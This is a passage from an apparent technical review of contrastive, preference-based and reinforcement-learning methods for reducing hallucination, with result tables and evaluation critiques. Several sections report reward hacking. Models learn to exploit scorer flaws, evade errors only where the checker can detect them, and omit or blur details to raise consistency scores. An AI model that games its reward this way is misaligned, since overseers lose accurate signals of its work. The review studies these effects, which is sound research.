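| Unlikelihood | FactCC-style | 32.93 | 24.46 | 50.60 | 35.09 |
| Unlikelihood | entity swap | 32.90 | 23.94 | 49.77 | 32.37 |
| Unlikelihood | mask and fill, names | 33.21 | 24.22 | 51.01 | 48.57 |
| Unlikelihood | low-confidence | 32.01 | 26.30 | 50.82 | 48.66 |
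| CLIFF | other articles | 33.18 | 24.88 | 50.99 | 52.18 |
| CLIFF | FactCC-style | 33.15 | 24.50 | 51.02 | 49.62 |
| CLIFF | entity swap | 33.30 | 25.67 | 51.05 | 50.96 |
| CLIFF | low-confidence | 33.35 | 25.47 | 51.05 | 50.05 |

CLIFF with low-confidence negatives raised QuestEval on XSum by 0.26 points. With more than 11,000 test articles, that gain is statistically significant, but it is tiny on a 100-point scale. The 0.11-point gain on CNN/DailyMail was not significant. PEGASUS gained more, from 32.50 to 33.21 on XSum and from 50.21 to 50.85 on CNN/DailyMail.

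Unlikelihood training was less predictable. With the same negatives, CLIFF scored higher on QuestEval in 12 of 14 comparisons using BART and 11 of 14 using PEGASUS. Unlikelihood training on FactCC-style negatives lowered BART's FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail from 49.07 to 35.09, even though FactCC had learned to detect this kind of error. Using entity swaps as negatives lowered the score even more.

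Both methods take their wrong names from the article, so the penalty may have taught BART to avoid names that the article supports. That would explain why mask and fill, which requires names from outside the article, did BART little harm. But PEGASUS's FactCC score rose by a point with the FactCC-style negatives. BART's QuestEval score fell by only 0.34 points, so it is unclear how many more errors its summaries contained.

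Three judges compared the new summaries with those of the cross-entropy model for 100 articles from each dataset. Each cell gives the percentage of judgements in which the new summary was better, then the percentage in which it was worse. The rest were ties.

| Training and negatives | XSum consistency | CNN/DailyMail consistency | XSum informativeness | CNN/DailyMail informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
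| Unlikelihood, mask and fill | 26.3 / 11.7 | 17.3 / 3.0 | 6.3 / 13.0 | 18.0 / 11.0 |
| CLIFF, other articles | 21.7 / 10.3 | 20.7 / 2.3 | 5.3 / 14.7 | 17.3 / 8.0 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence | 31.3 / 7.0 | 20.0 / 2.3 | 8.7 / 13.0 | 15.7 / 8.7 |

These preferences show a much clearer improvement than the scores. On XSum, judges found that low-confidence negatives made the summary more consistent in 31.3% of judgements and less consistent in 7.0%, a net improvement of about 24 points. If each net improvement had raised a summary's QuestEval score by ten points, the average would have risen by 2.4, but it rose by only 0.26. One likely reason for the mismatch is that QuestEval responds poorly to corrections. Ramprasad and Wallace later found that its scores did not rise meaningfully when annotators corrected an error. The small QuestEval gain is therefore weak evidence for or against CLIFF, and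 the case for the method rests mainly on the judges' preferences.

Their task favoured the new summaries, though. The judges saw the baseline's errors highlighted but had to find any errors in the new summaries themselves. They could also accept content that Wikipedia confirmed, so a true addition like "Wayne" would not count against a summary. Both problems make the new summaries look better against the cross-entropy baseline than they should, but they affect every row equally, so the rows can still be compared with each other. Using low-confidence negatives did clearly better than using other articles' summaries as negatives on XSum, but no better on CNN/DailyMail. There is therefore little sign that deliberately wrong summaries contributed anything on CNN/DailyMail beyond the contrastive term itself.

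Some of the improvement came from leaving details out. The cross-entropy model wrote that Tesco was selling its American food chain "in a deal worth about 150m", when the article gave £150m as Tesco's cost of disposing of it. CLIFF's summary omitted the figure. Under the judges' instructions, such a deletion counts as a gain in consistency and no loss of information. The judges still rated CLIFF's XSum summaries less informative more often than they rated them more informative, so the summaries may also have lost some correct content. However, agreement on informativeness was low, and the difference is small.

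### Changing a name in the source

In *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Song, Park and colleagues (2024) retrained CLIFF with three random seeds. On XSum, BART's QuestEval score rose from 32.94 to 33.32, more than the variation between seeds. On CNN/DailyMail, it rose from 50.99 to 51.07, almost no change.

They also tested whether the model was taking names from the article or from memory. They replaced a name throughout an article and its reference summary, turning Daniel Radcliffe into Rupert Grint, for example, and compared the probability of the correct name before and after. A model that takes the name from the article should give both about the same probability. On XSum examples chosen because the pretrained model favoured the original name, the probability fell by 0.752 for BART trained with cross-entropy and by 0.742 for BART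 trained with CLIFF.

CLIFF therefore did almost nothing to make BART follow the article when the article conflicted with what BART had learned. Adding articles with replaced names to the training data reduced the fall to 0.113 and gave about the same QuestEval score as CLIFF. An ordinary consistency score would not have shown this difference, because real articles seldom contradict what a model has learned.

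### Penalising only the wrong words in dialogue

In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) returned to word probabilities but marked which words were wrong. Their method, MixCL, trains BART to discuss general topics using what it has learned from Wikipedia. The model has no source to consult when it answers, so the results concern factuality. The paper calls false statements "intrinsic" hallucinations and irrelevant ones "extrinsic", which differs from all the definitions used for summaries.

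MixCL starts with a correct statement and finds or generates a wrong one that the model is likely to confuse with it. It then replaces part of the correct statement with a phrase from the wrong one. For example, the French footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris, so the mixed statement might be that he was born and raised in "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". A word to which the model gives probability p adds −ln p to the loss if it comes from the correct statement and −ln(1 − p) if it comes from the wrong phrase. The loss therefore still encourages the model to predict "born" at full strength, which the whole-sentence penalty would have reduced.

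Three experts checked 100 responses on topics that had appeared in training and 100 on new topics. The share they judged factual rose from 76% with ordinary training to 89% with MixCL on the training topics, and from 82% to 87% on the new topics. With 100 responses, the five-point rise could easily be chance. A version of BART that selected a Wikipedia passage before answering scored 89% on the training topics and 91% on the new topics, so MixCL matched retrieval only on the training topics.

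Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the overlap between each response and the correct Wikipedia sentence. On familiar topics, the full method scored 22.3. Dropping the contrastive term lowered the score to 19.1, and keeping it but choosing negatives at random lowered the score to 20.8. About half of the contrastive term's benefit therefore depended on negatives that the model might confuse with the truth.

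### Contrast in larger language models

In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) applied a loss like CLIFF's to Llama3-8B-Instruct, using the last token's vector instead of an average. The model wrote its own training examples from a set of passages and questions. According to one passage, AM General produced a civilian Humvee in 1992 after Arnold Schwarzenegger lobbied for it. For a question about the year, one wrong answer adds an invented film cameo, another gives 1989, and a third says only that Schwarzenegger owned two of the vehicles.

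Fu tested the model on passages that deliberately contradict common sense. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 57% to 76% on one dataset and from 40% to 54% on another. Fu's stated objective has no cross-entropy term, so the rise is evidence that changing representations can change what a model answers. But better prompts alone reached 69% and 52%, so most of the gain needed no training. Contrastive decoding also needs no training, and it did slightly better than the prompts. It adjusts each next-word choice by comparing the model's normal predictions with those from a weaker model or an altered input. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's gains in models that describe images to changed decoding behaviour, not to less hallucination.

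Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, used contrast to teach models when to abstain. They asked a model each question several times and chose its positives and negatives by how often it was right:

| How often the model was right | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | A correct answer | "I don't know" or a wrong answer |
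| Sometimes | A correct answer | A wrong answer |
| Seldom | "I don't know" | A wrong answer |

The loss again compares hidden vectors and adds cross-entropy. The main measure is the "truthful rate", the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or rightly declines. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, as percentages:

| Model and method | Correct answers | Right refusals | Truthful rate |
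|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 28.0 | 45.2 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, adaptive contrast | 37.3 | 40.9 | 78.2 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt only | 50.8 | 5.9 | 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.4 | 40.8 | 72.2 |
| Mistral-7B, adaptive contrast | 24.4 | 49.0 | 73.5 |

The contrastive method made LLaMA-2 refuse more often without losing correct answers, which ordinary fine-tuning did not do. Mistral's truthful rate also rose, but its correct answers fell by more than half. On a second set of questions, from a different source than the training data, Mistral had a truthful rate of 77.0% but answered only 9.3% of questions correctly.

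A truthful rate is therefore not very informative without the share of correct answers. The balance also depends on the boundary between "sometimes" and "seldom". Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cut LLaMA-2's correct answers from 42.7% to 15.7%.

*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) also begins with abstention, then gradually shifts the training towards factual answers. It trains a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors placed before the input, and subtracts the cross-entropy of a hallucinated answer from the loss. This adds ln p to the loss, which keeps falling without limit as the hallucinated answer's probability p approaches zero, whereas the unlikelihood penalty levels off at zero. Another term limits how far the outputs can move from those of the original model.

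### Near misses

MixCL did better with confusable negatives than with random ones, and Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied that effect directly. They fine-tuned two copies of Mistral-7B on school science questions, one on correct answers and one on wrong answers. To answer a test question, their combined model, Likra, picks the option with the highest

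ln p(answer | correct-answer copy) − ln p(answer | wrong-answer copy).

The original model chose correctly 60% of the time. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 66%, and adding the wrong-answer copy raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers brought out knowledge the model already had, since so few examples can't have taught it much science.

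They varied the plausibility of the wrong answers to see which kind helped most. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer is "table salt", a near miss is "salt water", an irrelevant answer is "reduce the energy requirements", and unrelated text is "is playing the piano". Near misses worked best, though even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%. Training on correct answers alone barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, which supports Cao and Wang's reason for adding negative examples.

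Part of the gain may instead come from the wrong-answer copy learning how the benchmark's writers word wrong options, since the wrong options in the training and test questions come from the same benchmark.

Likra also only chooses between answers it is given. Hamdan and Yuret say that its two-part design makes it hard to use for generating text, and suggest using it to detect hallucinations instead. Near misses also cause a problem in training a summariser that doesn't arise in multiple choice. The closer a wrong summary is to a correct one, the more correct words it contains, and an unlikelihood penalty on the whole text makes those words less likely too.

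## Preference pairs labelled for factual consistency

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on a good response and a bad one, but it scores them as a pair. The loss depends on how much more the model favours the good response than it did before training. DPO only needs a label for which response is better, whereas MixCL needs the wrong words marked. For factual consistency, this label usually comes from a checker or another model, so its mistakes enter the training data.

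### The loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that in the best solution, the reward for a response y to a prompt x equals

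β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. The extra term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so the language model can learn from the pairs directly. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the margin and the loss are

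m = ln [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − ln [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

L = −ln σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If two responses begin with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel in m. When the two summaries differ only in the place name at the end, DPO therefore does not train the model to change the probability of "owl", but unlikelihood training on the whole text does.

For the news item about the swimming pool, the preferred response is "Ann Reid proposed the closure", which matches the item, and the rejected one is "Tom Hale proposed the closure". The table shows invented log-probabilities for the reference model and for two possible results of training, with β = 0.1.

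| | Reid sentence | Hale sentence | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −12 | −11 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trained model A | −7 | −16 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Trained model B | −14 | −23 | 10 | 0.31 |

Model A is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the correct sentence. Model B is about a seventh as likely as the reference model to write it, but has the same loss because its probability of writing the wrong sentence has fallen even further.

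### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Real training often produces a model like model B. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it occurs on test examples as well as training pairs.

Whether displacement does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. In the pool example, it could go to "A councillor proposed the closure", which the source supports, or to "The mayor proposed the closure", which it doesn't. The training loss is the same in both cases because neither sentence is in the pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states formally that a response gets no preference signal if it never appears in the data.

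Razin and colleagues trained small and medium-sized models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This displacement was worst when the model's internal representations of the two responses were similar, and removing such pairs prevented the fall in refusals.

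Factual pairs often differ by only a name or a number, so they could be at risk too. A growing margin is therefore weak evidence that a model makes fewer unsupported claims, and checking whether it does requires examining what it writes.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers have four main ways to decide which response is better, and each can teach the model something besides support from the source.

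| Source of the label | Preferred response | Rejected response | What else the model may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker's ranking | The one with the higher score | The one with the lower score | Whatever wording or length the checker favours |
| Agreement among checkers | The one that all of them score higher | The other one | Biases that the checkers share |
| Correction | A revised version | The first draft | The reviser's style, and to keep errors the detector misses |
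| Synthetic errors | The original text | A copy with errors added | To avoid the style and error types of the corrupted copies |

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, an early example of using a checker to rank responses. It targets factuality, since the model writes biographies and medical answers from memory. For each of 296 people, the researchers sampled ten short biographies and scored them against Wikipedia with FActScore. In each pair about the same person, the higher-scoring biography became the preferred response. Another version of FactTune scores responses by a model's agreement with itself instead of checking them against Wikipedia.

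Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FactTune with Wikipedia labels raised the average number of correct claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut the number of incorrect ones from 5.2 to 2.0. In medical answers, correct claims rose from 11.8 to 12.5 and incorrect ones fell from 6.8 to 3.5. The model therefore didn't improve its score by saying less. Tian and colleagues don't report an abstention rate, but these counts make a large rise in refusals unlikely.

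FActScore supplied both the training labels and the counts used for evaluation, so Tian and colleagues also had people check answers from Llama-1-7B, the other model in the smaller study. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies, about the same gain as FActScore showed. On medical answers it rose 18 points, from 66% to 84%, compared with 27 points by FActScore. FActScore overstated the medical gain, but the human ratings confirmed most of it. The raters also used Wikipedia, so they tested FActScore's verdicts but not its choice of evidence. FLAME and FactAlign are later methods with the same aim.

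### Correcting existing preferences

People sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of preferring an elaborate answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra". Training on this pair with DPO would teach the model to give the wrong answer. The paper's method, F-DPO, corrects such pairs before training.

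One dataset of 45,000 preference pairs was built from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 general preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as factual or hallucinated, and the two responses were swapped if the preferred one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. A language model also added two or three plausible errors to correct answers. In 20,000 of the final pairs, the preferred response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated. In the rest, both responses have the same label.

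For those 20,000 pairs, F-DPO also subtracts a constant λ from the margin:

L = −ln σ(β(m − λ)).

Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. In the pool example, a margin of 10 reduces the strength of DPO's next update to σ(−1), or 0.27 of its maximum, while the strength of F-DPO's is still σ(9), almost 1. F-DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart at nearly full strength until the margin approaches 100. Chaduvula and colleagues show that a larger λ produces a larger margin, but this doesn't show that the factual responses became more likely.

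The main results use new prompts from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that score below 5. The table gives these rates as percentages, along with results on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts.

| Model | Skywork, original | Skywork, DPO | Skywork, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
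| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate on Skywork for five of the seven models, which supports the concern about existing preferences. F-DPO did better than DPO for all seven and better than the original model for six. Most of the benefit came from λ. For Qwen3-8B, swapping the mislabelled pairs lowered DPO's rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while adding λ without swapping lowered it to 15.0%.

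The headline result is that F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on Skywork fivefold, from 42.4% to 8.4%. On AlpacaEval the rate rose slightly, but the original model was already at 1.7% there and had little room to improve. Its 42.4% on Skywork is harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini also rated 49.2% of the original model's Skywork answers as inadequately helpful, and F-DPO reduced that to 12.4%, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from fixing answers that were poor in other ways.

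GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and evaluated the results, so the evaluation isn't independent. Its prompt was strict for labelling and lenient for evaluation, but it had no source or search to check answers against in either case, so the same factual errors could affect both. The strict prompt also counted answers as hallucinated if they were vague or omitted important facts. F-DPO therefore trains for completeness as well as truth, which may be why helpfulness on Skywork rose for all seven models.

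GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample of outputs. That supports the scores in general, but doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate on outputs from before and after training. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions using fixed answers, provides more independent evidence. Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct answer to 50.0% of the questions originally, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The test measures how well the model recognises true answers, so it doesn't show how often the model writes false ones.

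Chaduvula and colleagues report helpfulness, but not the number of claims or the abstention rate. The abstention rate matters because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, can score refusals as factual. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 9 to a response that declined to explain how to break an agency's encryption. It gave a 1 to a response that went along with the request, partly because that response promoted illegal acts. Some of the improvement in factuality could therefore come from a change in which requests the model accepts.

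### Synthetic errors and model size

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, trained Qwen2.5 models to summarise news, using only synthetic errors as rejected responses. They replaced names and other details in a correct summary with false values, then had Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase some sentences and add unsupported information. GPT-4o split each new summary into statements and judged the share that the source supported:

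| Model size | Original | Fine-tuning on correct summaries | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappears at three billion parameters. Even the gain of 0.04 for the smallest model is uncertain, since the standard deviation of its DPO score is also 0.04. Larger models may already avoid the kinds of error that Lakara and colleagues inserted, and so have less to learn from the pairs.

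The type of error also affected the score. The smallest model scored 0.71, below ordinary fine-tuning, when trained on pairs with only changed details. Adding one paraphrased sentence with unsupported content raised the score to 0.77, but using heavily paraphrased summaries instead left it at 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that heavy changes lead the model to learn the preferred summary's style instead of its faithfulness.

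GPT-4o didn't create the errors, so it is more independent than F-DPO's judge, although Lakara and colleagues also used its scores to choose which version of each model to keep. On summaries that people had already labelled, its scores averaged 0.81 for those with hallucinations and 0.97 for the others. Shorter summaries tended to score higher, so they also reported completeness on a five-point scale. Compared with fine-tuning, DPO raised completeness from 2.54 to 2.66 for the smallest model but lowered it from 3.52 to 3.43 at three billion parameters. Lakara and colleagues do not report abstention.

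### Agreement between two metrics

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, built each pair from two of a model's own summaries. They used either its two most probable summaries, or its most probable summary and one written by always choosing the most likely next word. They scored both summaries with SummaC-Conv and with SBERTScore, which measures how similar the summary's sentences are to the source's. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs where the metrics disagreed about which summary was better.

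They tested four models on XSum and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. These are the XSum results. The last column shows how often ChatGPT preferred the new summary to the old one for overall quality.

| Model | Size | AlignScore, before and after | FactCC, before and after | ChatGPT preferred the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 406 million | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 51.4% |
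| LLaMA-3.2 | 3 billion | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 42.0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 39.0% |

BART and GPT-J improved far more than LLaMA and DeepSeek. Unlike those two, they had first been fine-tuned on XSum's flawed references, so they had more errors to correct.

The labels clearly helped. An earlier method, which assumes that the model's most probable summary is the better one, reached an AlignScore of 62.0 with BART and the same kind of pairs, compared with 86.6 with the labels. Discarding disagreements helped less reliably, raising AlignScore in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pairing method and lowering it in the other five.

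Very similar pairs also worked better than dissimilar ones. BART reached only 72.0 when the rejected summaries came from random sampling and shared much less wording with the preferred ones. This does not necessarily contradict Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs cause displacement, because they measured similarity in the model's internal representations and found that shared words did not reliably identify the harmful pairs.

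AlignScore and FactCC were not used to label the training pairs, but they aren't fully independent of the metrics that were, since SummaC-Conv, one of the labelling metrics, was trained partly on FactCC's data. All of these metrics could also give higher scores to summaries that stay closer to the source's wording, and some DPO-trained models do copy more, so agreement between metrics doesn't rule out a shared bias.

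Ye and colleagues also used ChatGPT as a less closely related check. It rated more summaries fully correct after training and, in most cases, found fewer errors in nouns, verbs and quantities. But it rated the old summaries higher for overall quality in seven of eight comparisons across the two datasets. Its explanations showed that the old summaries had more detail, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the trained models leave some details out to reduce the risk of error. They don't count how many claims were lost or report refusals, and the main results include no human judgements. The large AlignScore gains could therefore reflect fewer errors, less content or closer copying, in unknown proportions.

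### Drafts paired with their revisions

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest evaluation of the 2026 methods, because clinicians counted the errors without knowing which model had written each summary. The models turned doctors' hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. To create the training pairs, a detector marked possible errors in each draft and the model revised it, repeating the process if necessary. The revision was then used as the preferred response and the draft as the rejected one.

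One detector, MedCat, links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard vocabularies. The other, based on the MedAlign guidelines, is a language model with instructions for finding errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, two clinicians annotated each summary and resolved their disagreements:

| Method | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
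| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| DPO on MedCat pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on human-written summaries nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians writing discharge instructions can use information that isn't in the hospital notes, so the model probably learned to add unsupported details, as summarisers trained on XSum's references do.

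DPO on the MedCat pairs roughly halved the errors, from 29 to 15, without requiring each new summary to be revised. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.6, so the improvement is just over two standard errors. The table reports the best DPO variant, so it may slightly overstate the gain.

Revision with MedCat removed nearly all the contradictions but left more unsupported facts than the original drafts had. Surprisingly, DPO training on such revisions had the opposite effect, cutting unsupported facts by two thirds but leaving contradictions at eight, so the model didn't simply learn to reproduce the revisions. It may have learned to add less to what the notes contain, which wouldn't stop it from distorting them, but the counts are too small to be sure.

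The preferred summaries differed from the drafts in more than their errors, because the revision prompt also told the model to add important missing information and to use the notes' exact terms where possible. Training on these pairs could have reinforced those changes too. Clinicians rated the trained model's summaries more relevant, at 3.90 compared with 3.23, which is some evidence that it didn't reduce errors just by dropping useful content. But Seethakantha and colleagues don't report summary length or abstention, and a raw error count favours shorter summaries.

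The evidence for the smaller models is weaker, because only one clinician counted their errors. Errors fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B. Without any extra training, Gemma made as few errors as the trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model twice its size.

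## Rewards for consistency with a source, with evidence or with oneself

DPO learns from pairs that somebody has labelled in advance. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses that the model writes during training, so the checker keeps having to judge text that training has already changed. Several such methods reward "consistency", but the word covers three different objectives:

- Consistency with a source is agreement with a given document. It can establish support, but not truth.
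- Consistency with outside evidence is agreement with an encyclopedia or search results. It can establish factuality as far as the evidence goes, but not whether a particular document supports a claim.
- Consistency with oneself is agreement among a model's own answers. It establishes only that the model is confident.

### How a reward changes the model

Many recent methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve mathematics problems. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and a checker or other scorer gives each one a reward r. The response's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

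Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one. Suppose a model writes four summaries of the news item about the swimming pool, and the reward is the share of claims that the item supports:

| Summary | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Reid proposed closing the pool, which opened in 1974 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
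| Ann Reid proposed closing the pool, which opened in 1947 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tom Hale proposed closing the pool, which opened in 1974 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tom Hale proposed closing the pool, which opened in 1947 | 0.0 | −1.41 |

If all four summaries had made the same mistake, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. GRPO can only make a correct answer more likely if the model sometimes writes one. Larger groups are more likely to include a correct answer, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that comparing responses within a group also saves memory, because older methods need a second model to predict the expected reward.

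Training on a reward alone can teach a model to exploit the scorer's flaws, so most methods add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as

β(ρ − ln ρ − 1),

where ρ is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current model's, and β is 0.04. The penalty is zero if the probability hasn't changed. It is 0.056 if the token has become ten times as likely, and 0.27 if it has become a tenth as likely. The penalty has nothing to do with truth, so it resists a correction just as it resists a new error. Some recent recipes leave it out. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, does so for simplicity and to save memory.

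### Consistency with a source

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded summaries that an NLI classifier judged to follow from the article. They started from T5 models trained on XSum in the ordinary way and used an older algorithm than GRPO. The total reward for a summary y of an article x was

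(1 − α) ln P(entailment) − α ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, so a larger α keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Three people rated each summary of 100 test articles. The table gives percentages for the largest model (11 billion parameters). "Filtered" means ordinary training on only the 60% of references that the classifier accepted. The two reward-trained models differed in how randomly they sampled summaries as well as in α.

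| Training | Supported, by the classifier | Supported, by raters | Salient, by raters | Concise, by raters | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Cross-entropy, filtered | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

This is some of the best evidence that a consistency reward can reduce unsupported content, since the raters' figure doubled. It rose much less when the same classifier was used only to filter the training data. A question-based metric not used in training also rose, from 41 to 55.

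The classifier's score is still a poor guide to how many errors remain. The classifier judged 36% of summaries unsupported before training and 5% after it, while the raters judged 73% unsupported before and 43% after. If the 100 articles are typical, the classifier therefore wrongly accepted at least 37% of all summaries before training and at least 38% after it. Training seems to have removed mainly the errors that the classifier could detect. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct errors that the reward misses.

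Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported. In 28, the error was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, although the article didn't give his job. They consider the job title correct and suspect that the classifier accepted many such additions because it relied on information from its training. A stricter classifier might therefore have improved the summaries further.

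The model also reduced errors by leaving things out. Roit and colleagues studied 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the new summary omitted a detail, and in 13 it used vaguer wording, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". With α at 0.1, summaries became 18% shorter and shared fewer words with the references, though they copied from the article only slightly more. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shrank its summaries to half the length of the references.

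Many of the details lost from the large model's summaries may not have mattered, since raters found the summaries more salient as well as more concise. But raters had to answer "no" if a summary deviated even slightly from the quality they were judging, so an unsupported detail may have lowered the original model's salience score too. Nobody counted how many correct facts the summaries lost.

### Paying for good writing only when the text is supported

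Rewarding a model only for supported content can make its writing worse. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding a reward for writing quality that a response can earn only if it contains no detected hallucination. They first trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B to mark unsupported passages and compare the quality of two texts. The reward for support is 1 if the reward model marks nothing. Otherwise it is the marked share of the response, made negative, so a 200-character response with 40 characters marked gets −0.2 and no reward for writing quality.

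The natural alternative is to average the two rewards, with writing quality scaled from 0 to 1. Averaging also ranks every unmarked response above every marked one, since unmarked responses get at least 0.5 and marked ones get less. The two methods differ mainly in how they rank marked responses. With averaging, a polished response with 10% of its text marked can get 0.45, while a plain one with 5% marked gets −0.025. HARPO gives them −0.1 and −0.05, so the response with less marked text scores higher.

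HARPO also reduces the share of creative writing in the training data, from 95% at the start to 5% at the end. In the results for Qwen3-4B, the first two columns give the percentage of responses marked as hallucinated, on 831 documents from Vectara's leaderboard and 2,556 questions from MultiHopRAG, a dataset whose questions require evidence from several documents. The other two columns give scores on a benchmark of difficult prompts, where higher is better.

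| Training | Summaries marked | Answers marked | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Support reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
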